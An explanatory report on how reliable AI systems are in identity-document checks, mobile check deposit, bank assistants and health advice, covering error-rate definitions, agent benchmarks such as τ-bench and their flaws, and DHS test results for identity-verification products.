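# How reliable AI systems are in routine services (identity documents, banking, exams and medical diagnosis), and how their failure rates are expected to change

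## What do these systems do, and what counts as a failure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now check passports and driver's licenses, read the amounts on deposited checks, answer bank customers' questions, score exam papers and advise people on their symptoms. American banks have used machines to read checks since the 1990s, while assistants that can hold an open conversation about an account or a chest pain are only a few years old. The usual measure of reliability is the failure rate, the share of cases in which a system gives a wrong result or no result. This rate depends on which cases evaluators count and what they consider wrong, and both vary from one service to the next.

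### One customer, three systems

Suppose a customer opens a bank account on her phone. The bank must first tie the application to a real person, a task called identity proofing. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), a US federal standard that private firms may also adopt, divides this task into three steps. The first is resolution, in which the service collects her identity document and a few details (name, date of birth, address, a government number) until it can distinguish her from everyone else it serves. The second is validation, in which software examines the photographed document for signs of forgery, compares the barcode or machine-readable strip with the printed text, and checks her details against official or otherwise credible records. The third is verification, which checks whether the document belongs to the person holding the phone. Often, the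 software compares a selfie with the portrait on the document, and a separate test looks for a mask, a printed photograph or a screen in front of the camera. The bank then approves the application, refuses it or asks the customer to try again. If the process is fully automated, no employee has to review any of these steps.

A week later she deposits a check by typing in the amount and photographing the check, as described in Citi's *What is Mobile Check Deposit?* According to the Federal Reserve's *Check Image Analysis*, software then cleans up the image, converts the printed and handwritten parts into text, and compares the account and routing numbers with the issuing bank's records. It also looks for duplicates and for signs of alteration, such as mismatched fonts and odd signatures. Duplicates are a risk because the customer still has the paper check after a phone deposit. *Remote Deposit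 Capture*, from the US credit union regulator NCUA, gives the example of a member who deposits a check by phone and then presents the same check in person. When the analysis is done, the bank pays the check, returns it, holds it, or flags it for further work.

Late one evening, she feels a tightness in her chest and asks a general assistant about it. The assistant uses what she types and, if she allows it, her medical records and the readings from her phone or watch (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Its reply can include warnings about how serious a condition may be and help in deciding whether to wait for an appointment or seek emergency care, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and its executives repeated this at the wider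 launch in July, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. But a reply that her chest pain can wait until Monday is still a judgment about urgency, and it makes sense to count it as right or wrong.

### Narrow systems and general assistants

The document checker and the check reader are narrow systems. Each takes one kind of input and chooses from a short list of outputs. A tester can run a few thousand passports, some genuine and some forged, through the document checker and count the mistakes.

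The assistant is built on a large language model, a model trained to predict text, and has no short list of possible responses. Some banks are moving toward assistants of this kind. EMARKETER's *GenAI moves into banks' customer-facing apps at Lloyds* reports that Bank of America's Erica, launched in 2018, and the older assistant at the British bank Lloyds use an earlier kind of language processing. For its new assistant, Lloyds has chosen a system that breaks a request into parts, plans what to do and carries out the plan with software tools, according to FF News, a trade outlet. A language model that can act through tools is called an agent. Even a modest product can handle a wide range of requests. FF News reports that Blue, the assistant of the Spanish bank BBVA, handles up to 150 queries and transactions, enough to answer more than 3,000 questions.

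All this makes failures harder to list in advance. An agent may misunderstand the question, look in the wrong account, or make a transfer twice. One Lloyds tool turns a customer's question about her spending into code that searches her transactions. Even if the bank's records are correct, the answer can be wrong because the code searched for something she didn't ask about. Somebody also has to judge whether a reply is wrong, and one examiner might pass a reply that gives the right balance but leaves out a pending charge, while another might fail it. The same question may also get different answers when asked twice, which makes failure rates even harder to measure.

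### Five ways a case can end

When the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a passport is genuine, a case can end in one of five ways. The advice on chest pain fits the same scheme if a real emergency counts as the "bad" case the system should catch.

| Outcome | Passport | Check | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The system passes a genuine passport or stops a forged one | The bank pays a good check or stops a forged one | The advice fits the patient's condition |
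| False acceptance | A forged passport passes | The bank pays a forged check | A patient with a heart attack reads that she can wait |
| False rejection | The system turns away a genuine passport | The bank returns a good check | A patient with a strained muscle goes to the emergency room |
| No result | The photograph is too blurred to process | The software cannot read the printed bank line | The assistant gives no usable answer |
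| Referral | A trained employee examines the document | A clerk reviews the check | A nurse takes over the conversation |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad cases that a system passes as good, and the false rejection rate is the share of good cases that it turns away. Adding the two rates together gives nothing useful because they have different denominators. Some errors fit neither category, such as when software reads a handwritten 1 as a 7 or an assistant states the wrong balance. These errors also count toward the failure rate.

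Failure statistics can easily omit cases in which the system returns no result. For example, stray writing across the numbers at the bottom of a check can keep the software from reading them, according to Radiant Credit Union's *Mobile Deposit Troubleshooting Tips*. For identity documents, Temoshok and colleagues define the false acceptance and false rejection rates as shares of the documents that the system processed, so photographs it could not process may not be counted. Suppose 150 of 1,000 honest applicants cannot produce a usable picture, and the software rejects 85 of the other 850. Its false rejection rate is 10%, but 235 applicants, nearly a quarter, have failed to get through.

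Referral means that the system declines to decide and passes the case to a person. (Older papers call the share of such cases the reject rate, which is easily confused with false rejection.) Advice to see a doctor counts as an answer, right or wrong, because no person has taken over the case. A referral is not a failure in itself, but it takes up staff time, and a system that referred every case would never fail but would be useless. A low failure rate should therefore be reported together with the referral rate. Sometimes the rules require referral. If a search of stored faces suggests that our applicant already has an account, Temoshok and colleagues forbid the service to turn her down until someone has reviewed the match by hand, because she may have a twin.

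### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Narrow recognizers commonly work by computing a score. For a selfie, the score measures how closely the face resembles the portrait on the document, and the system declares a match if the score is above a threshold set by the operator. Raising the threshold lets in fewer impostors but rejects more honest customers who have a new beard or poor lighting, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the operator needs a better recognizer or better pictures. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* treats false acceptance as the measure of security and false rejection as the measure of usability.

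Setting the threshold means deciding which error does more harm. For one-to-one face comparison, Temoshok and colleagues allow at most one false match in 10,000 and one false non-match in 100, so they tolerate wrongly refusing genuine applicants at 100 times the rate of accepting impostors. For document checks, they allow up to 10% of either error. This looser limit matters because a forger who prints his own face on a document with a stolen identity will match the portrait, so even a strict face-matching limit won't stop him. The bank then has to rely on the document check and any other fraud controls it runs.

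Developers make an assistant built on a language model more cautious or more reassuring through training and instructions, rather than through a single setting. They still have to trade missed cases against false alarms. An assistant that sent everyone with chest pain to the hospital would miss none of their heart attacks, but its advice would be worthless.

Doctors describe the same two errors by how often a test is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. In the terms used above, sensitivity is one minus the false acceptance rate, and specificity is one minus the false rejection rate. A checker that passes 10% of forged passports therefore has a sensitivity to forgery of 90%. The term "false positive" can cause confusion because in medicine it means a false alarm, while in face comparison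 a positive is a match, so a false positive lets an impostor in.

To judge how far to trust a particular refusal, a bank needs the base rate as well as the two error rates. The base rate is how common the thing looked for is among all the cases the system sees. Suppose a document checker misses 10% of forged passports and rejects 10% of genuine ones. If 10 of 1,000 passports are forged, it stops nine forgeries and turns away 99 of the 990 genuine passports, so more than nine in ten of its refusals are wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 are forged, it stops 90 forgeries and turns away 90 genuine passports, so half of its refusals are wrong. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases, though a program that accepted every passport would score 99% in the first.

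The same arithmetic applies to illness. Heart attacks are rare among people who ask an assistant about chest discomfort and much more common among those already in an ambulance. A warning with the same sensitivity and specificity is therefore more likely to be correct for a patient in an ambulance.

### Severity, and the people who did the work before

A failure rate counts every failure equally, but failures differ in how much harm they do and whether anyone can undo it. A wrong balance is usually a nuisance that the customer can correct by checking her statement, though it may cost her a fee if she pays the rent relying on it. A refused passport can keep someone from getting a bank account or a benefit for weeks, but a person can still reverse the decision. If a system misses a heart attack and the patient dies, the harm is permanent.

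False acceptances are less likely to be noticed than false rejections, because an honest customer who is turned away will often complain and a successful forger has no reason to. The victim of a false acceptance may never have heard of the bank. This is why Temoshok and colleagues require the service to send a notice of each successful identity check to a validated address or phone number, with instructions for what to do if the recipient took no part in it.

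Even a low failure rate can affect many people when a system is widely used. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If one in 10,000 of them received dangerous advice (a hypothetical rate), that would be more than 30,000 people a week.

The people who did this work before AI systems also made mistakes. Tellers misread checks, clerks pass forged documents and doctors miss heart attacks. The rules for human inspectors reflect this. Temoshok and colleagues require a yearly test of the staff who compare faces and inspect documents, and they want the training in face comparison to cover relatives and twins. An AI system should therefore be judged by whether it makes more or fewer errors than those people did on the same cases, and whether its errors are worse. A system that halves the number of mistakes but makes the remaining ones in the most dangerous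 cases may be no improvement. Its weaknesses can also affect more places than a careless clerk at one desk, because a forger who finds a flaw in a widely used program can exploit it at every bank that runs it.

An AI system's health answers can be compared with a doctor's or with whatever help the person could otherwise get. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI asked physicians to answer health questions with unlimited time and internet access, and a second panel of physicians compared their answers with the model's. The panel found missed warning signs in the physicians' answers too. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, but the study does compare human and machine answers directly. It does not compare ChatGPT with the help available to someone with chest pain at eleven at night. According to OpenAI figures reported by Axios, seven in ten health conversations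 in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. For many of those people, the realistic alternative may be a web search, a telephone line or waiting until morning.

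## How is a failure rate measured, and how far can the figure be trusted?

A bank can measure how often its AI assistant fails by running it on a benchmark, watching volunteers use it, trying it out on real customers, or reviewing cases it has already handled. Each method catches some failures that the others miss, so two figures for the same product can differ widely even when both are reported honestly.

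### Four kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for customer service, with 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the AI agent being tested can't see, such as to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair for the cheapest version. The agent talks to the customer, reads a policy document, and uses software tools to look up or change records. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the one the correct actions would have produced, and that the agent told the customer any figures they needed.

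Anyone can repeat such a test cheaply on any number of models, but the customers are simulated. Two annotators who reviewed 100 conversations for *VitaBench* (2025), another benchmark of this kind, gave the simulated customers 9.48 out of 10 for keeping to the facts and instructions they were given. That is reassuring about the simulation, but real customers have no script, and they forget their order numbers and change their minds.

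In a scenario test, volunteers act out a task with the real product, for example by photographing their own passports. The test therefore includes glare, old phones and people who misread the instructions. For medical advice, the volunteer usually has to work from a description of somebody else's illness, so she can't notice a symptom it leaves out, such as pain spreading to her arm. In tests of identity checks, the testers have to supply the forgeries, which may be less convincing than those made by a criminal with money at stake.

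A randomized trial randomly assigns real customers to the assistant or the existing service, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the assistant. A field trial without random assignment provides weaker evidence because customers who choose the assistant may have easier questions. Both kinds of trial need many participants to detect rare harms. A trial needs about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of serious errors from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The vendor may replace the model before the trial has recruited that many people.

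In an audit, someone takes finished cases and works out what should have happened. These cases have the right mix of customers and problems, but the auditor must be able to establish the truth afterwards and must include cases that nobody thought suspicious. The document checker in the earlier example misses one of 10 forged passports and passes 891 of 990 genuine ones. An auditor would have to re-examine about 900 accepted passports to expect to find that one forgery, and would never find it by checking only the passports that the software flagged.

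### Why containment is misleading

Many companies report containment, the share of conversations that never reach a person, which their chat software can calculate without an audit. LiveChatAI's *Chatbot Containment Rate in 2026* gives the example of a bot that handles 1,000 conversations in a week and hands 250 to staff, for a containment rate of 75%.

Now suppose that 200 of the other 750 customers gave up. At most 550 got what they came for, and some of those may have left with a wrong answer, but containment is still 75%. According to LiveChatAI, most analytics tools by default count a customer as contained if she asks one question, ignores the reply and closes the window. Ada, which sells customer-service software, complains that customers are also counted as contained when they leave after a series of menus takes them to a dead end. Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates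 with analytics* gives another example, the customer who finishes the chat and then phones the company because she still has no answer.

A bank can therefore raise its containment rate by hiding the button that reaches a person. Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* compares this with the older practice of rewarding call centers for short calls, which led staff to rush customers and cut off the difficult ones. These are trade sources and don't establish how many contained customers gave up, but the formula is flawed however many did.

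A better count starts by sorting conversations by how they ended. A book chapter from the publisher Manning counts resolved requests and planned transfers to staff as successes, and abandoned chats and unplanned escalations as failures. It puts customers who never wanted a chatbot in a separate group. Someone still has to check that the "resolved" requests received correct answers.

### How many clean trials are enough?

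A document checker that catches all 100 forged passports in a vendor's test may still have a false acceptance rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the vendor needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one forgery gets through.

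The trials must test the kind of failure being measured. Testing a system on 3,000 genuine passports doesn't show how often it misses forgeries, and if 1% of live applications are forged, a bank would need about 300,000 applications to see 3,000 forgeries. The trials must also be independent. Testing 3,000 copies of one forger's template gives little more information than testing one copy, and 100 volunteers who each try 30 times give less information than 3,000 volunteers who each try once. The 3/n rule also doesn't account for a test set that is easier than real life.

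Benchmarks for agents are often too small to measure failure rates precisely. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run at Princeton, the leading entry passed 56% of the 50 tasks in a single run. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is roughly 42% to 70%, which includes the tenth-place entry's score of 44%. Even an agent that passed all 26 of 26 tasks could have a true failure rate of about 11%.

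### Long tasks and repeated attempts

Most requests to an agent take several steps, and the errors compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, and any mistake spoils the result, a task of m steps succeeds with probability s^m. With 99% success at each step, an agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks and 61% of fifty-step tasks. To complete 99% of twenty-step tasks, it needs 99.95% success at each step.

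Actual agents can do better than this when they notice and repair a mistake, and some steps matter far more than others. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied three models on τ-bench and separated steps that change something, such as a cancellation or a refund, from steps that only look something up. About 14% to 18% of all steps were changes. Each extra or missing change, compared with a successful run, cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on the shop tasks and by 87% to 96% on the airline tasks. Each extra or missing lookup cut them by 1% to 19%. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because τ-bench compares final databases, which lookups can't alter. But a wrong refund also harms customers more than an unnecessary search does.

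A single average also doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again at the same task. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. (Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits programming, where a developer can test several drafts and keep the one that works.) To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes, and divides the number of ways to choose k runs from the successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. If nine of ten runs succeed, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain no failure, so pass^2 for that task is 80%.

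In tests on shop tasks, GPT-4o passed about 61% on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task on all eight attempts, was only about 25%. If every task were equally hard, pass^8 would be about 2% (0.61^8), so some tasks must have been much easier for the agent than others.

An unsteady agent that succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten tasks would have the same average success rate as a steady agent that always succeeds at nine of them and never at the tenth.

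| | Unsteady agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Outcome consistency, in the last row, is the mean over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time at every task. A small number of runs inflates the score. With five runs per task, the unsteady agent would score about 0.71 on average, rather than 0.64.

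A bank would probably prefer the steady agent, because the bank can find the tenth task and send it to a person. If it hasn't done so, the customer with that task may prefer the unsteady agent, since the steady one will fail however often she tries, while two attempts with the unsteady one would both fail only once in a hundred times. A second attempt helps her only if the first failure did no lasting damage.

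### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under the same conditions tests only part of what customers need. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that τ-bench does not reword the requests or make the tools fail. Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions, that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues defined in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a Princeton study presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They drew on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

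| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative spread of cost, time and similar quantities |
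| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Wording | Accuracy on reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
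| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and also tested five rewordings. In separate runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They set the models' randomness setting to zero where they could, and warn that the results may overstate the reliability of agents run at higher settings.

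The predictability measures start from the agent's own estimate, after each task, of how likely it is to have succeeded. For calibration, the tester sorts the tasks into bins by stated confidence. If bin b holds n_b of the N tasks, with average confidence c_b and actual success rate y_b, then

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|.

Discrimination ignores the size of the numbers and uses only their order. The tester pairs every success with every failure:

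discrimination = pairs in which the success had the higher confidence ÷ all pairs.

This is the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking in which ties normally count as half. The Brier score combines both qualities. If c is the confidence on a task, y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and T is the number of tasks, then

Brier score = 1 − (1/T) × Σ (c − y)².

(Elsewhere the Brier score usually means the squared error itself, so that lower is better.)

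Suppose two agents each get seven of ten cases right. The first reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is a perfect 1, but its discrimination is 0.5, no better than guessing, and its Brier score is 0.79. The second reports 95% confidence on the cases it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong. Its calibration is only about 0.88, but its discrimination is 1 and its Brier score is 0.97. A bank that wants to send doubtful cases to staff should choose the second agent, despite its lower calibration, because its confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong.

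None of these measures replaces accuracy. On the leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with an accuracy of 32.1% has an outcome consistency of 0.69, while another with an accuracy of 78.5% has only 0.50. The less accurate agent is more consistent because it fails at much the same tasks every time. An agent can also get the top robustness score by doing equally badly before and after a change.

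The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, and instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit. They calculate safety as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore has a safety score of 0.99, which would raise most averages. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, so a bank should ask for the frequency and severity separately. It should also ask how they were judged, because this study used a language model, which can make mistakes.

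Engineers in older fields define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition can't yet be applied to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what requests an agent will receive or what conditions it will work under. A bank can come much closer to stating all three for a check reader.

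### When the test is wrong

All these figures depend on a correct answer key. Cuadron and colleagues went through the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench one at a time and found faulty answers or instructions in 24, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. In one faulty task, the airline's policy allowed compensation for a delay only after the customer changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another key had tickets booked in the wrong passengers' names. Others accepted only one sequence of actions where the policy allowed several.

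Cuadron and colleagues also judged that 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks gave the simulated customer too little detail. In one task, the customer was to pay with "the credit card" although she had two on file, and the answer key accepted only one.

With the corrected airline tasks, GPT-5's apparent failure rate fell from 54.7% to 21.1% without any change to the model. Cuadron and colleagues also gave the simulated customers fuller instructions, which can make a conversation easier, so marking errors don't explain the whole drop. Errors in the answer key distort the other measures too. For example, an agent that is confident and right, but marked wrong, will look overconfident.

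Tests can also understate failure rates. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Yao and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent can also pass after processing a return without the customer confirmation that the policy requires, because the final database is the same either way.

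According to Zhu and colleagues, a test task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested (task validity), and a pass should mean that the agent completed the task (outcome validity). Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found the same problem in a well-known set of coding tasks. Under stricter checks, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

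No score, high or low, is safe to accept until someone has read a sample of both the passes and the failures. The version of the test also matters, because *SEATauBench* (2026) implies that a recent release of τ-bench revised tasks outside its telephone-company section.

### Leaked questions and drift

Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers find its mistakes, but developers may also collect its questions and answers as training text. A model that has seen them can score well from memory and still fail at a new request of the same kind. Test questions can also leak outside training. In December 2025, the Princeton team removed an agent from *TAU-bench Airline* because the file of worked examples that came with it contained questions from the test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new variants of their tasks, and a bank can also test a system on a private set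 of its own past cases.

The software around a model also affects its score. *TAU-bench Airline* lists OpenAI's o4-mini twice at the same setting, with scores of 56% and 18%. The gap is too large to be chance, and probably comes from a difference in the program that connects the model to its tools. A model's score may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a bank's own product using that model will work.

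A failure rate can change after testing, as the cases, the tools or the model change. This is called drift, and it can make an accurate figure wrong within months. Cases change when forgers learn which documents get through or governments issue new passport designs. Tools change when a programmer renames a field or reorganizes a database. Over several rounds, *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) altered the programs that connect agents to outside tools and data, and most kinds of change made the agents perform worse. The three leading models it examined closely could still call tools, but the changes disrupted routines that used to work, and the agents made many needless errors as they tried one thing after another.

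The provider may update the model without notice under the same product name. Three thousand trials of the old version without a failure are then weak evidence about the new one, which may fail in different places even if it is better on average. Rabanser and colleagues want organizations to review the effect on reliability before they change a model or its instructions, and to repeat their tests at regular intervals.

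Small repeat tests can easily miss drift in the failure rate. Suppose a bank's assistant normally fails in 1% of cases, and the bank checks 500 new cases each week. The bank should expect about five failures a week, or ten if the failure rate doubles. An alarm set to go off at ten or more failures would give a false alarm about once in 30 weeks, and would miss a real doubling in almost half of all weeks. With 2,000 cases a week and an alarm at 30 failures, the bank would catch the doubling in about 19 weeks out of 20.

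## How often do automated identity checks fail?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the most detailed public tests of identity-checking software at a laboratory in Maryland. In its Remote Identity Validation Rally of 2025-26, most products matched faces well, but most accepted too many forged documents. Only two of 18 products met every minimum requirement for telling a live person from a photograph or a mask. In 2024, DHS reported on an earlier round of the same three tests. It identified products only by aliases in both rounds, but some vendors have since announced which alias was theirs. These vendors have mostly done well, so the named results make the market look better than it is.

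### What can go wrong at each step

The applicant first photographs her document, and glare, blur or a poor camera can spoil the picture. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, distinguishes two resulting failures in its draft certification rules, *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025). A failure to acquire means the software gets no usable image, and a failure to extract means it has an image but can't read the information it needs. If every attempt by a genuine applicant ends in one of these failures (the vendor may allow up to five attempts), the laboratory must count a false rejection. In the earlier example of 1,000 honest applicants, this rule gives a false rejection rate of 23.5%, compared with 10% under Temoshok and colleagues' definition.

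The software then has to decide whether the document is genuine. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of document fraud, explains that identity cards carry features for an inspector to check by hand, such as raised elements and ink that reacts to ultraviolet light. An ordinary phone photograph captures neither. It may capture a hologram or fine background printing, but the software may not examine them. The task is harder in the United States because its states, territories, tribes and federal agencies issue hundreds of valid types of photo ID, according to 18F (2018), a government technology office. A chip in a passport or card gives much stronger evidence, since it holds cryptographic proof of who issued the document. But reading a chip takes suitable equipment, and many remote services can't use chips.

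Next, the software has to find the printed portrait and convert it into a form it can compare with a selfie. In the 2024 face-matching test, 55% of the errors occurred while software was extracting the portrait, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Many products had trouble with portraits that appeared rotated in the picture.

Face matching can reject an honest applicant who no longer looks much like her portrait, or accept an impostor who looks enough like the person whose card he holds. The liveness test (presentation attack detection) can mistake a live person for a fake, or the reverse. A mistake at one step can also cause a failure at another. The research arm of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS S&T, 2022) warned that subsystems can interact in unexpected ways and introduce errors that affect the entire system.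 For instance, a badly cropped portrait could cause a good face matcher to reject the card's owner.

### Matching a selfie to the portrait

DHS tested 16 face-matching products in 2025-26 with 1,632 volunteers and three phones, an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. It set minimum "thresholds" and stricter "goals". Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, an announcement by one of the vendors, lists them:

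| Error | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Software can't process the selfie | 5% | 1% |
| Software can't process the portrait on the document | 5% | 1% |
| False rejection of a genuine user | 5% | 1% |
| False acceptance of an impostor | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Ten products met all the thresholds, and five of those met all the goals. Three products rejected more than half of the genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the test laboratory, suggested that wrong settings or image-processing problems might explain such high rejection rates. A bank could learn almost nothing about a particular product from an industry average, because the results vary so widely.

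The false acceptance rate also depends on how closely the impostor resembles the card's owner. DHS first paired people at random, so a young man might be compared with an elderly woman. But someone who borrows a card or buys a stolen one will look for an owner who resembles them. When DHS used impostors of similar age, sex and race, the median product's false acceptance rate rose about 11-fold, and only three of the 16 products stayed within the 0.01% goal. Paravision claims to be the only vendor to do so and meet all the other goals. Shufti, another vendor that met the main goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of this kind, or 0.02%.

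Some of these figures look more precise than they are. In the random pairings, Paravision counted 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, compared with 60 to 146 for the other products that met the goals. But all those comparisons come from 1,632 people, so they are far from 8 million independent trials. Paravision reports that its worst result for processing documents was one failure in 298 Maryland licenses photographed with the Pixel, but the 95% upper bound on that failure rate is about 1.6%, above the 1% goal.

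In 2024, one of 16 products met every benchmark for face matching, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. Two others missed a benchmark only because they accepted fewer impostors than it specified. The 2025-26 goals set no lower limit on false matches, so it is probably fairer to compare three products in 2024 with five in 2025-26. Both tests used the same phones and nearly the same number of volunteers (1,633 in 2024), and DHS may have reused the pictures. But the entrants may have changed, so the rise from three to five is weak evidence that any given product improved.

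In the 2024 round, vendors were supposed to supply software with its threshold set to accept one random impostor in 10,000. Of 14 products, four accepted at least three times that many, and five accepted less than a third as many. An operator therefore can't assume that a setting labeled "1 in 10,000" will produce that rate on its own customers. Sirotin's rule of thumb is that impostors similar in age, sex and race to the person they impersonate succeed about ten times as often as random ones. To accept only 1 in 10,000 of these similar impostors, the operator would need a threshold that accepts about 1 in 100,000 random ones.

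Arun Vemury, who led the testing at DHS, has said that machine learning cut error rates in facial recognition tenfold in a decade, according to GovCIO Media's *How AI Will Continue to Advance Biometric Tech*. That is a round figure for the whole field. Another tenfold gain would do little for most applicants, because the median false rejection rate at the matching step was already about 0.2% in 2024. Cutting it to 0.02% would spare 180 of every 100,000 genuine applicants from rejection, while even the best all-round document checker in the later test rejected more than 3,000.

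### Telling a forged document from a genuine one

Document checkers did much worse. DHS tested seven of them on genuine American cards and on fraudulent ones obtained with help from its investigators' laboratory. *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, a page by another vendor, Microblink, gives the threshold as 10% for each type of error. Biometric Update found that five of the seven products exceeded the threshold for accepting fraudulent cards, and four exceeded it for rejecting genuine ones. Only Microblink's product stayed within both limits.

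| Product | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| DVS 6 (Microblink) | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| DVS 5 (Incode) | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| DVS 3 | Just under 5.7% | Over the threshold |
| DVS 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |

The last of these products accepted fewer than 3% of genuine cards and more than 10% of forged ones, so a forged card was more likely to be accepted than a genuine one. The product blocked most fraud, as Biometric Update had expected of such a strict product, but this doesn't show that it can detect forgeries, because rejecting every card would block even more.

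The names and exact rates of the top two products come from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Vendors' own accounts need checking against such reports. Incode's 13.79% error rate on fraudulent submissions missed even the looser threshold, although the company writes on its website that its software identified them "at the rates required by the program goals". Incode did meet the goals for false rejection and for system errors, which measure how reliably the software runs.

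It is also unclear which documents the checkers had to examine. Biometric Update describes cards from Maryland and California, while Microblink describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC. A checker that has learned only two states' designs may do badly on the rest, which would be a problem for a bank with customers nationwide. Results also depend on the quality of the fakes. FIDO's draft sorts forgeries into four levels, from a new photograph glued over the old one to counterfeits that only special equipment can detect. It requires a false acceptance rate below 10% at each of the three lower levels and leaves out the highest. An overall rate could be below 10% just because the laboratory used many crude fakes.

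DHS has published too little about the 2024 round to show whether document checking improved. It tested 12 products on 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes, and found that results varied with the phone and with the state that issued the card. It withheld the detailed error rates, which Vemury called "quite large" in an interview for Nextgov's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025). According to the article, DHS was worried that publishing the rates would inform criminals. DHS recommended choosing products with error rates below 10%, and the federal identity standard then adopted that figure. The limit seems to be based more on what products could achieve than on how much fraud a bank can tolerate.

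### What these rates mean for 100,000 applicants

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for accounts and that 1,000 of them, or 1%, use forged documents. If Microblink's and Incode's products made errors at the same rates as in the DHS test, the applications would end like this:

| | Microblink's rates | Incode's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries that pass | 9 | 138 |
| Forgeries stopped | 991 | 862 |
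| Genuine applicants refused | 3,119 | 594 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 76% | 41% |

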